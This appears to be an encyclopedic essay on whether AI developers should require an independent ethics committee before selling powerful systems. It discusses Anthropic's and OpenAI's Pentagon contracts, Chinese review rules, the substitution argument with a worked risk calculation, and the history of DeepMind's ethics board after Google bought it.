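# Should AI developers require an independent ethics committee before they sell powerful systems?

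## What it means to make a sale depend on an ethics committee

An AI developer makes a sale depend on an ethics committee when it refuses to sell unless a standing group that answers to neither the buyer nor the seller may judge whether the deal and the resulting uses are morally acceptable. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, sought such a condition when Google bought their company in 2014, and some employees of AI companies asked for one over the military contracts of 2025 and 2026. Companies also call such a group an ethics board, a council or a review panel. Readers cannot tell what powers the group has from its name, and those powers depend largely on what the developer is selling.

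### Two kinds of sale

When owners sell a company, the buyer acquires the developer itself, including its code, data, staff contracts and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make a trained model work. A developer that sells access keeps all of these and lets a customer use the system for a fee. It can host the model on computers it manages and let the customer send requests over a network, or it can deliver a copy that runs inside the customer's own systems. Delivering a copy is in many ways closer to selling the company than to hosting access, because of how little control the seller has afterwards.

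A developer keeps the most control when it sells hosted access. It can screen customers before it admits them and cut them off later. Partly for this reason, *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) suggests that companies offer powerful models this way instead of publishing them for download. The developer can also replace the model, or filter what goes in and out with classifiers, programs that flag forbidden requests. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) says that under OpenAI's contract for classified work with the Pentagon, the model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, OpenAI engineers with security clearance assist the government, and the company could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms. Withdrawing service can be expensive. Anthropic, another large US developer, says it gave up several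 hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

A seller may be able to switch off a customer's access without having the right to do so. OpenAI's contract contains an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the buyer use the system for anything the law permits, alongside some stated limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. As OpenAI describes it, the right to terminate depends on a breach. If the customer found a use that broke no term but that an ethics committee would condemn, OpenAI could perhaps tighten a filter, since it says it keeps full discretion over its safeguards. A seller without that discretion may well breach the contract by cutting the customer off, unless the contract makes the committee's verdict a ground for doing so.

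A seller has much less control over an installed copy. In a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) described what Anthropic could do with the version of its model Claude that the Pentagon used. Anthropic's role in deployment ended once it had supplied the model to the department or a prime contractor. It could not view the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. (In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect activity it considers harmful as it happens, and sometimes intervene.) Anthropic's usage policy did contain use restrictions, which are contract terms that forbid named uses after the sale. They prohibited mass surveillance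 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the court described the policy as "a purely contractual limit". The evidence for Anthropic's lack of control is unusually solid, because the government had justified its measures against the company partly by the fear that it might disable the model during an operation, yet failed to produce any evidence of how it could.

The seller of an installed copy can still sue for breach if it learns of one. It can also refuse to supply the next model, which may be more effective. Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new one to replace it, so a customer who wants to keep up with the field has to come back. Until then, the model's trained refusals are the only restraint that works without the buyer's cooperation, and a buyer who holds the weights may be able to remove them with further training.

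After selling a company, the former owners usually have only the buyer's promises in the purchase agreement to rely on. They could sue if the buyer broke one, but would have trouble showing a financial loss if the buyer put the technology into a weapon. The developer now belongs to the buyer, who appoints its directors and can have it waive any promise the buyer made to it. Founders who stay on can argue or resign. Problems can arise even if the buyer acts in good faith. Schuett and colleagues warn of "mission drift", a gradual shift from safety and ethics towards profit that can follow a merger or acquisition. A committee meant to outlast a sale therefore needs rights of its own, or somebody outside the buyer's control to hold them.

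### Committee, audit, licence and board of directors

An ethics committee is external when neither the seller nor the buyer employs or controls most of its members. Schuett and colleagues instead distinguish boards by legal form. Their external board is a separate entity under contract to the company, and their internal board consists of employees. A separate foundation whose members the company picks and can dismiss at will would therefore be external by their definition but not by the one used here.

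In an internal review, the seller's own staff or executives vet its sales. They know the product and can get information more easily than outsiders can. But management can disband the reviewers at any time, and reviewers who object to a lucrative contract have to oppose the people who decide on promotions.

A safety auditor does a different job from an ethics committee. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines such an audit as outside verification of leading developers' claims about safety and security, plus a check of their systems and practices against relevant standards, by people with deep access to confidential information. An auditor could find a system reliable, secure and exactly as described without settling whether it should be sold to a particular secret police force. The two jobs overlap somewhat on deliberate misuse, which is one of the four categories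 of risk the paper lists for auditors to examine, and an ethics committee could sensibly read an audit report before it decides. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits when they buy AI, in which case the buyer sets the condition for the sale.

A licence is permission from the state, and selling without a required one is illegal. The United States has no formal licence for releasing AI models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The same section disclaims any authority to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. But ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export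 controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the public lost access to them. The department had lifted the controls by June 30, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, counts this episode, and the limited first launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as de facto licensing. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the events support the narrower claim that a US developer may in practice need the government's approval before a broad release. That approval has depended on national security, especially on what the models can do in cyberattacks, whereas an ethics committee would look at who is buying and for what purpose.

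A company's board of directors is closer to the decision than any of these outsiders. Directors set strategy, oversee risk and can replace senior executives, so they could stop a sale. They also owe their duties to the company, and if the company is for sale, the buyer will soon choose the directors. Directors often work part-time and depend on management for their information. An ethics committee can advise them, but Schuett and colleagues point out that it usually cannot force them to do anything.

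### The comparison with research ethics boards

Medicine offers the obvious precedent. Before researchers begin a study on human subjects, they submit their plan to a committee and wait for its approval. The committee is called an institutional review board in the United States and a research ethics committee in many other countries. The practice grew out of grave abuses in earlier experiments. According to *EthicAlly* (2025), a paper on an AI tool that helps researchers prepare for such reviews, the law in most jurisdictions now requires ethics review of biomedical studies. Social scientists face much the same requirement from universities, journals and funders.

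Research ethics review can become hard to avoid even where no statute requires it, because a researcher needs a university, a journal and a funder. An AI developer has similar leverage only over a buyer who cannot easily get an equivalent system elsewhere. Schuett and colleagues propose that an AI company's ethics board could act as a kind of institutional review board for model releases, with a remit wider than protecting human subjects, but a company would have to choose to set this up.

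The United States has no general law that makes ethics approval a condition of selling an AI system. China comes closer to having one. In April 2026, ten government bodies issued rules that require universities, companies and other organisations to have their own ethics committee or an outside service centre review AI work that may pose ethical risks (unofficial translation in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). At least five members must attend a full review. The reviewers normally have 30 days to approve the project, approve it with changes or refuse it, and they can suspend or end it later. A panel of experts organised by the authorities then checks the first decision on certain high-risk projects, including the development of systems that can influence public opinion.

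The Chinese rules cover research, development and "other activities", but do not list a sale as a trigger for review. Applicants have to describe the expected fields of application and the groups who will use the system, but the list of required materials mentions no buyer or terms of sale. A regulator might stretch "other activities" to cover a sale, though little in the text suggests that this was intended. If an organisation uses its own committee, the review is internal unless most of the members come from outside and are free of the organisation's control. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* adds that the rules carry no penalties, so the authorities would have to punish violations under existing laws such as the Cybersecurity Law.

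### Seven features of a committee

Seven features are enough to describe any such committee and compare it with another. Meta's Oversight Board is a useful example of several of them because Schuett and colleagues document its constitution in detail, although it rules on Facebook and Instagram content, not sales.

1. The trigger is the event that starts a review. It could be every sale, every sale to an army or a police force, or a request from management. A committee that can meet only when the company asks will not hear about the deals that the company would rather not discuss. Some triggers come after the sale, such as a new use or a fixed date; the Chinese committees must generally look at an approved project again within twelve months.

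2. The mandate is the question that the members may answer and the standard they apply. One committee may judge a whole deal, another only particular uses. The word "ethics" does not settle the standard. Introducing its translation of the 2025 draft of the Chinese rules, CSET, in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), a Georgetown University research centre, explained that reviewers would confirm that a technology neither endangers lives nor undermines "the Communist Party-led social order".

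3. Somebody appoints the members and somebody can remove them. Schuett and colleagues argue that a committee is more independent if it chooses its own later members, and that nobody should be able to remove a member over the substance of a decision. Members of the Oversight Board serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

4. Somebody pays. Meta funds a trust, the trust funds a company, and the company contracts with the Oversight Board's members, who reportedly earn six-figure salaries. The layers put some distance between a member's pay and any single ruling. All the money is still Meta's, and Meta appoints the trustees.

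5. The members see some information and not the rest. To judge a sale they need at least the buyer's name, the draft contract and the planned uses; to judge conduct afterwards they need records of use. Here the kind of sale matters again. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, so a committee that relied on Anthropic for its information could not have seen them either.

6. The members may or may not be free to publish their findings without the company's consent. A committee that can only recommend gets much of its influence from the prospect of a public quarrel or a resignation. In a classified contract, secrecy law may rule out the first of these.

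7. The decision may or may not bind. Advisory power is the right to recommend, which the company may ignore. Binding power is the right to stop, delay or attach conditions to a sale or use, enforceable against the company or the buyer. Schuett and colleagues think an external board can obtain binding power by contract, possibly with a clause that lets the company's directors override it by an equal majority. Even so, the worst legal consequence for a company that disobeys is liability under that contract. In 2023 they knew of only one AI company ethics board with binding decisions, the Oversight Board. For sales there is a further catch, which is that a contract between the committee and the seller does not bind the buyer. The buyer has to accept the committee's decisions as a term of the sale.

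### One sale before two committees

Suppose a company called Calder makes software that recognises people in drone footage, and a border ministry wants hosted access to it. Calder's ethics committee has seven members, five of them outsiders. The committee reads the draft contract and concludes that the ministry may use the software to find lost or injured people, but not to identify people at demonstrations.

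If the committee can only advise, its chair sends Calder's chief executive a memo. The chief executive replies that both uses are legal and signs the contract unchanged. The members can resign and, if their charter allows it, publish the memo.

If the committee has binding power, the contract gives the ministry access only after the committee approves in writing. It also turns the committee's conditions into use restrictions and requires Calder to show the committee the usage logs every quarter. The ministry objects and could refuse the deal, but it signs. In the third quarter, the committee finds searches at a demonstration in the logs. It orders a suspension, and Calder closes the account the same afternoon. If Calder had installed a copy on the ministry's own servers, the committee could still have ordered a suspension, but Calder would have had to go to court to enforce it, and would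 have known about the searches only if the ministry had handed over accurate logs.

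## The arguments for and against insisting

In the Calder example, the committee's conditions went into the contract because the border ministry wanted the software enough to sign. The ministry could have bought from a competitor that had no committee. Calder would then have lost the sale, and the demonstrators would have been no safer. Anyone who wants developers to insist has to explain why that risk is worth taking.

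### Why a seller might insist

A seller earns money only if a sale goes ahead, so it is tempted to believe whatever makes the sale look acceptable. The people who would suffer from misuse are rarely its customers and take no part in the negotiations. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020), the political theorist James Christensen imagines an official who approves an arms sale to an oppressive regime without looking at the evidence. The sale does no extra harm, and anyone who had read the evidence would have expected that, but Christensen thinks the official still appears to act wrongly. Buyers want weapons to affect other people and pick a supplier for some advantage it offers, so a seller should presume that its sale will make the victims worse off until it has checked.

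That presumption fits face recognition for a border force better than a chatbot that drafts memos. Where it fits, a sales department is badly placed to apply it, and outsiders with no stake in the revenue should do better. But outsiders may refuse too often, because they take the blame if an approved sale ends badly and lose nothing if they block a harmless one.

The timing of the sale matters as well. A seller can do little about an installed copy and less about a company it no longer owns, so it should get its conditions while the buyer still wants something from it. Military AI is a partial exception. According to SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (2026), from a Stockholm peace research institute, many such products will need constant monitoring, updates and refinements from their suppliers during use, and armies without the technical skill to manage them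 will rely on the suppliers' advice. A supplier in that position keeps some leverage after delivery. But by then officers have built the system into their operations, and a company that holds back an update in wartime will look as if it is endangering soldiers. It is easier to agree the conditions at the start. (The sale may even be rather late. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, points out that companies make the design choices that shape these systems long before deployment.)

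A developer that sets up its committee before any particular buyer appears also protects itself against its own later decisions. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, gives a recent example. On February 25, 2026, Anthropic largely removed the central commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was not to train or deploy models until adequate safety mechanisms were in place. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic could do this because it had written the policy itself, whereas it would have had more trouble removing an outside body with contractual rights.

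Fixing the committee requirement in advance may also help in negotiations, since a buyer has little reason to press a salesperson who really cannot waive it. The drawback is that the company remains bound even when it would be right to relax the requirement. If Anthropic's chief scientist was correct that holding back alone would only have given the lead to less careful rivals, keeping the promise might have done harm.

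### Responsibility for what the buyer does

These arguments would matter little if only the buyer were responsible for misuse. A senior Pentagon official came close to that view in the dispute with Anthropic, saying that legality was the Pentagon's responsibility as the end user, according to TechCentral.ie.

Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue instead that people are responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them. Someone who throws a rock at another person's head is to blame even if he refuses to think about where it will land, but someone whose breathing sets off a killing machine she has never heard of is not. Trusilo and Danks argue that developers can foresee the use of almost any civilian AI system in conflict. They cite a battlefield assistant, demonstrated by the defence contractor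 Palantir, that ran on an open model from the research group EleutherAI. They found no evidence that anyone had designed the model for war.

They argue that a developer bears this responsibility by default but can reduce it, perhaps to nothing, by taking real steps to make the misuse less likely. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, watermarking the model weights, and monitoring and reporting uses related to conflict. They do not mention an ethics committee, though it would be a similar kind of step. They also exclude systems built explicitly for security. However, their argument should apply even more strongly to a developer that signs a contract with an army, since it can hardly call military use unforeseeable.

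The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) is the most widely recognised statement of a seller's duties. Under Principle 11, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights beyond complying with national law, so it is not enough for a seller to show that the buyer's plans are legal. Principle 13 covers harms directly linked to a company's products through its business relationships, including those with states, even harms the company did not contribute to. Companies should start their checks early, because contract terms can raise or lower the risk, and a company can inherit risks through a merger or acquisition.

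The seller's next step depends largely on its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever causes the harm. It should use any leverage it has and, if it lacks leverage, look for ways to gain it, such as working with other companies. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account the harm that leaving might cause. The more complex the case, the stronger the reason to take independent expert advice.

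This helps those who want developers to insist, but it falls well short of their demand. Under Principle 18 a company may draw on "internal and/or independent external" expertise, so its own lawyers could be enough, and the text gives the advisers no veto. The Principles are also separate from legal liability. Courts applying international criminal law mostly ask whether a company knowingly gave practical help that had a substantial effect on a crime. In such a case, a committee's memo could be evidence of care if the company followed the advice, or of knowledge if it didn't.

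Buyers also have duties. In 2025 a United Nations working group explained how the Principles apply to states that procure and deploy AI systems, and to businesses that do so without developing AI. A seller that asks a ministry to accept human rights conditions is therefore asking for something close to what the ministry should already be doing.

### "If we don't, someone else will"

The substitution argument is that refusing a sale achieves nothing because the buyer will get an equivalent system elsewhere. Philip Hammond, then British foreign secretary, used it in 2014 after police in Hong Kong fired British tear gas at protesters. He said the police could have bought the gas from the United States, so its origin was rather immaterial.

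In a recent AI case, OpenAI took over the business Anthropic had lost after refusing the Pentagon's terms, as the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* describes. Elon Musk's Grok already had clearance for classified use during the dispute. Open models could make it even easier to replace a developer. In 2024, Trusilo and Danks guessed that within two or three years almost anyone could get models like those behind the military systems of the time.

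The British philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he does not. Glover thinks this is hard to answer for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. He also sees that the same argument could justify working as a hired killer or police torturer, since there will always be another applicant.

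Glover does not think the common response, asking what would happen if everybody did the same, works. Following the philosopher David Lyons, he points out that a full description of the act has to mention that an equally qualified replacement is waiting. If every scientist *in that position* took the job, the result would be the same as if this one did.

Glover is more hopeful about finding side effects of a refusal. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can do something more useful instead, which the replacement might not otherwise have done. Refusing on principle also slightly lowers the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects, which Glover calls spirals, reinforce themselves, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. A developer that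 publicly insists on an ethics committee may start a spiral by making it easier for the next developer to insist, and giving in may start one in the other direction.

Glover admits that side effects sometimes favour taking the job. He contrasts an unknown scientist, who has a large family and almost no chance of other work, with someone like Bertrand Russell, whose dissent would have been widely noticed. A small AI company with one possible customer is much like the unknown scientist, while the few developers at the frontier are closer to Russell.

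Many people would say that the scientist should refuse regardless of the consequences. Glover names this attitude after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that falsehood might come into the world, but not with his help. Glover admires people who live by this principle but thinks it gives too much weight to one's own purity. In an example he takes from Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives and offer to release nineteen if a passing traveller shoots one. Williams thinks it is far from obvious that the traveller should accept, because people's integrity depends partly on what they can bring themselves to do. Glover replies that if the traveller refuses for the sake of his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved.

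Christensen instead challenges the factual basis of the substitution argument. A seller who relies on it has to know how much other suppliers can deliver, when, at what price, and whether their governments will license the export. If the seller is cheaper than its rivals, the buyer can spend the difference on more weapons. Yousif, in *'If we don't sell them arms, someone else will' is a myth*, adds that states can change arms suppliers, but that switching costs money and has tactical and strategic drawbacks. The Pentagon's quick replacement of Anthropic suggests that switching may be easier with AI models, at least for a buyer with several cleared suppliers. A small police force that has connected all its cameras to one product may find it harder.

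Christensen also argues that a sale can do harm even if another supplier would have sold exactly the same thing. The victims of an oppressive regime may reasonably take a foreign government's decision to arm it as a sign of contempt for them, and this insult adds to the suffering the weapons would cause whoever supplied them. But people have to know about a sale to feel insulted by it, so the argument applies only weakly to a classified contract for cloud software.

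A scrupulous seller faces a harder choice when its replacement would be worse. Wisor (2014), in *The moral problem of worse actors*, describes how the Canadian company Talisman Oil sold its stake in a Sudanese oil venture under pressure from human rights campaigners. The buyer, an Indian state company, cared less about such pressure and was less likely to follow good security, environmental and labour practices. Wisor concludes that it can be permissible, and occasionally obligatory, to do a bad thing so that a worse actor does not do it. He still considers the act objectionable, and thinks whoever does it should say so publicly, push for rules that make such choices rarer, and help to compensate the victims. He criticises companies that keep signing contracts with abusers because some unnamed competitor would be worse. He adds that a departing company can attach human rights conditions to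 its choice of buyer, which is similar to what DeepMind's founders wanted.

Ignoring replaceability altogether would be strange. MacAskill (2014), discussing career choice, argues that every moral theory should count making a difference as one important consideration. Everyday judgements may also take replaceability into account. The psychological model in *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2024) predicts that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace.

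The substitution argument is an objection to refusing to sell, but a developer that insists on a committee is still offering to sell. It loses the sale only if the buyer rejects the condition. If the buyer then gets an equivalent system on equivalent terms from a rival, the developer loses money but nobody else is worse off. A critic who claims that insisting does harm must therefore show that the buyer is fairly likely to turn to a rival whose system or terms are worse.

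### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that if Calder sells without any condition, the chance of serious misuse is 10%. A binding committee would cut that chance by 60%, to 4%, and an advisory committee would cut it by 10%, to 9%. There is a 30% chance that the ministry refuses the condition and buys from a rival with weaker safeguards, in which case the chance of misuse is 15%.

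The total risk is the chance that the ministry accepts times the risk under the committee, plus the chance that it refuses times the risk with the rival:

- Binding committee: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 15% = 2.8% + 4.5% = 7.3%
- Advisory committee: 0.7 × 9% + 0.3 × 15% = 6.3% + 4.5% = 10.8%

So Calder lowers the risk by insisting on a binding committee and slightly raises it by insisting on an advisory one. Insisting breaks even when the total risk equals the original 10%. If *r* is the probability of refusal, the total in percentage points with the binding committee is 4(1 − *r*) + 15*r*, or 4 + 11*r*. It reaches 10 when *r* is 6/11, or about 55%. With the advisory committee, the total is 9 + 6*r*, which reaches 10 when *r* is 1/6, or about 17%.

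Using the same refusal rate for both committees is a little unfair, since a buyer has less reason to reject a committee it can ignore. If only 5% of buyers refused the advisory committee, the total would be 9.3%, a small improvement on selling without one. The binding committee would still do better than the advisory one as long as fewer than about 48% of buyers refused it.

The result depends heavily on the rival's risk. If that risk were also 10%, either committee would lower the total at any refusal rate below 100%. If the rival's risk were 30%, the break-even refusal rates would fall to about 23% for the binding committee and 5% for the advisory one.

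A bigger problem is that the buyers who refuse are probably not a random sample. A ministry that plans to watch demonstrators has more reason to reject the committee than one that doesn't. Suppose the 30% who refuse would have a 20% chance of misusing the system if Calder sold it to them without the condition. The other 70% must then average about 5.7% for the overall figure to stay at 10%. The binding committee reduces the contribution of these safer buyers from 4 percentage points to 1.6. The buyers who refuse go to the rival, where their risk rises by half to 30%, so they contribute 9 points. The total is now 10.6%, slightly worse than with no condition. Calder therefore needs to know which buyers would refuse as well as how many.

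The calculation counts misuse of the rival's system the same as misuse of Calder's. Glover would probably accept that, apart from the side effects, but anyone who shares Solzhenitsyn's attitude would not. Trusilo and Danks also give Calder a particular responsibility for its own product. On such views, Calder could have reason to insist even if the total risk rose somewhat. The calculation also leaves out the software's benefits, such as finding lost or injured people.

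Finally, it assumes that the rival sells without conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the rival would insist too, in which case the ministry would go without the software and could not misuse it. The risk after a refusal then drops from 15% to 7.5%, and the total risk with a binding committee drops from 7.3% to about 5%. Since 7.5% is below the original 10%, no refusal rate could make insisting worse than selling freely. Several sellers acting together can therefore greatly weaken the substitution argument. Wisor doubts that such coordination is easy when there are many suppliers. He writes that campaigners against apartheid could hope to reach most of the countries that might invest in South Africa, but later campaigners could not do the same for Sudan.

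### What outsiders know, and whom they answer to

Some objections would apply even if no rival existed. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has objected to outside reviewers. A technical company might reasonably worry that outsiders won't understand what a system can do or what threats the buyer faces.

Outsiders' limited technical knowledge matters less than it seems for much of the committee's work. The committee has to judge who is buying and for what purpose, so somebody who has studied the ministry's police may be more useful than another machine learning engineer. Members can also hire technical advisers or read an audit. The Just Security article recommends including engineers and behavioural scientists alongside lawyers and people who have been harmed on the platforms concerned. Insiders are not always well informed either. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts.

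Classified work is harder to review. Committee members need security clearances, and if the government that grants them is also the buyer, it can choose its own judges by deciding whom to clear. A committee without clearances could approve or forbid whole categories of use from an unclassified description, but it would have to trust others to sort the actual operations into those categories. This problem seems to have no good solution unless the government cooperates.

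Another objection is that nobody elected the committee. An opinion article in The Irish Times in June 2026 argued that individual companies should not be the ones to set limits on military AI. The US government made a related point when it accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". If a democratic parliament has authorised a use, seven people picked by a software company have a weak claim to overrule it.

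But nobody elected the company's executives either, and without a committee they decide. A committee controls only one company's sales and cannot stop a state from buying elsewhere, building its own system or passing a law that compels supply. Many buyers are also not democratic. This complaint is also hard to combine with the substitution argument. A committee can veto public policy only if the state cannot easily replace the seller, and in that case insisting on a committee could change a great deal. The complaint is strongest against a developer with no real competitor, because its private committee would hold something close to public power.

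Review also takes time, and each additional person who reads a draft contract might leak it. A buyer in the middle of a war may reasonably refuse to wait a month for a committee to meet. The developer can reduce much of the delay by setting deadlines, approving routine uses in advance and letting a few members decide urgent cases, subject to later review by the rest, but it may then start treating every sale as urgent. A committee can also act too late. The Just Security article argues that a body which only reacts to individual cases after harm has occurred cannot keep up with AI, and calls for one that can look ahead.

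Leaks are harder to prevent without weakening the committee. Principle 21 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights says companies should tell the public enough to judge how they respond to a human rights problem, but may protect legitimate commercial secrets. A developer could bind committee members to confidentiality on that basis. This would take away most of an advisory committee's influence, but a committee with binding power could tolerate it because it could still stop the sale.

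### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using the appearance of ethical review to win trust or avoid regulation without changing conduct. An advisory committee suits this purpose because the company can announce distinguished members, mention them whenever a reporter asks about a contract, and still sign the contract. A respected, hard-working committee protects the company from criticism better than a dishonest or lazy one would.

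The Just Security article cites OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose decisions are not public. OpenAI added mental health features to its chatbot despite calls for caution, some from former employees, and the committee did not stop it. This is weak evidence that OpenAI ignored its advisers, because outsiders cannot tell whether the committee objected, approved the features with changes or never considered them. That uncertainty is a reason to distrust unpublished advice, since a company can ignore its committee without anyone outside knowing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, later came to doubt that governance structures produce safety at all.

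Defenders of advisory committees can answer that advice has some effect if the public can check how the company responded. Meta's Oversight Board can bind the company only in individual content cases, and its wider recommendations are advisory. A Board committee tracks Meta's responses to these recommendations and publishes an assessment. A Board member writing in Just Security believes this has created public accountability, which is plausible, though the member has an interest in the Board's reputation. The member still wants other companies to set up bodies with binding authority, appointed independently of the company and funded from several sources.

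An advisory committee can be worse than nothing if it weakens other safeguards. Legislators may hold off because a committee exists, or the seller's own staff may check contracts less carefully because they expect outsiders to do it. Either would raise the underlying risk. In the worked example, a rise from 10% to just over 11% would cancel everything the advisory committee prevents, even if no buyer ever refused it.

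## DeepMind's sale to Google and its search for an independent board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and promised, as part of the deal, to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg had founded the London laboratory in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. After the sale, DeepMind's leaders tried for years, without success, to make Google's promise irrevocable.

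### Three bidders and two conditions

Hassabis used to tell his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He gave up on independence when the big companies began to compete for researchers, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history based on interviews with more than 80 people. In 2012 Google won an auction to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students for $44 million. DeepMind had also bid but dropped out early. By the end of that year Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind.

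The founders set two conditions for a sale. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Google offered $650 million (other reports put the price at $600 million or at more than $500 million). Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to the conditions, and they sold to Google.

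The ethics condition came up in Facebook's bid and Zuckerberg turned it down, but it is less certain how much his refusal mattered. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in January 2017 that Google's offer had not been the best one financially, and that DeepMind took it partly because of the promised board. He added that he had not been privy to the details. Sebastian Mallaby gives other reasons in *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a history of DeepMind excerpted in the magazine Colossus. According to a *Book review* on the website LessWrong, Hassabis rejected Zuckerberg because Zuckerberg could not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing, and he chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The founders may well have cared about all of these things, so the difference between the two offers does not show how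 much money they gave up for an ethics board alone.

The founders had leverage because several people wanted to buy the company. Business Insider reported that Zuckerberg later credited Hassabis with using Facebook's interest to get a better deal from Google. Elon Musk, who already owned a stake in DeepMind, also tried to buy it in early 2014.

It is unclear whether the founders could have refused every buyer, because accounts of DeepMind's finances differ. Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis had plenty of cash and had sketched out a plan to fund research by designing games. Mallaby describes a company with less money. By late 2012, Peter Thiel, its first major investor, no longer wanted to put in more, and Hassabis disliked spending his time on fundraising. If Mallaby is right, the founders could choose their buyer but had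 much less choice about selling. Google then only had to offer better terms than its rivals, and since Facebook was offering nothing on ethics, a loosely worded promise could have been enough to win.

### What Google agreed to

Neither Google nor DeepMind appears to have published the terms of the sale, but the ethics board is the best documented of them. Efrati (2014) first reported it in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, which The Information published on the day the sale became public, citing two people familiar with the deal. Hassabis later confirmed that the board had been a condition of the sale, according to Android Authority, and Suleyman confirmed it in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours.

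But they confirmed only that there would be a board. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* pointed out at the time of the sale that outsiders didn't know how Google would structure it, who would sit on it or when anyone would consult it. Its independence is also in doubt. Metz and colleagues write that the founders insisted on an independent board, and Tallinn spoke of a "neutral" one. But when a reporter asked Hassabis about it in January 2016, he said, "It's an internal board".

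The evidence for the ban on military use is weaker. Metz and colleagues report it as a condition of the sale. Android Authority listed it among DeepMind's "ground-rules" for the relationship, but described it as something DeepMind refuses to allow, which could be company policy rather than a contract term. The evidence for a ban on surveillance is weaker still. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that DeepMind had drafted rules to keep its tools out of autonomous weapons and surveillance. A subsidiary's own rules protect very little, because the parent company can have them changed. A use restriction in the purchase agreement would be stronger if someone outside Google had the right to enforce it. The public record does not establish which kind of restriction DeepMind had.

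Hodson reported a far more ambitious term, citing a person familiar with the transaction. In the year before the acquisition, this person said, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety ReviewAgreement, drafted by senior London barristers. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control of its most valuable and dangerous technology. A second source, close to both companies, said all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

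The name of the contract and the detail about the barristers make it fairly likely that a document like this existed, but Hodson's only evidence of its legal force was one anonymous person's word. Much would depend on the wording, as two hypothetical cases show.

Suppose that in 2017 Google had wanted to sell a DeepMind image recognition system to an army. Nobody would have called the system AGI, so under the agreement as Hodson describes it, the Ethics Board would have had no say in the sale, and only the ban on military use could have stopped it.

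Suppose DeepMind builds a system that its founders consider AGI and Google considers a very good assistant. The founders would be in a strong position if the Ethics Board decided whether the agreement applies, but would have almost no leverage if Google decided. If Google took the system, DeepMind could hardly sue its owner, so the agreement would need to give a founder or a separate body an independent right to go to court. Hodson does not report that the agreement included such a right.

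The founders' behaviour also suggests that the agreement was not enough. They began to look for a different structure soon after the sale, which would be odd if the contract already secured what they wanted most. They may also have wanted control over DeepMind's work before AGI was developed, or doubted that the contract would hold.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board held its first meeting, the only one publicly known, on August 14, 2015, more than a year and a half after the sale. Three people familiar with the meeting told Metz and colleagues that it took place in a conference room outside Musk's office at SpaceX, his rocket company. Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page attended. According to Mallaby, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman did too.

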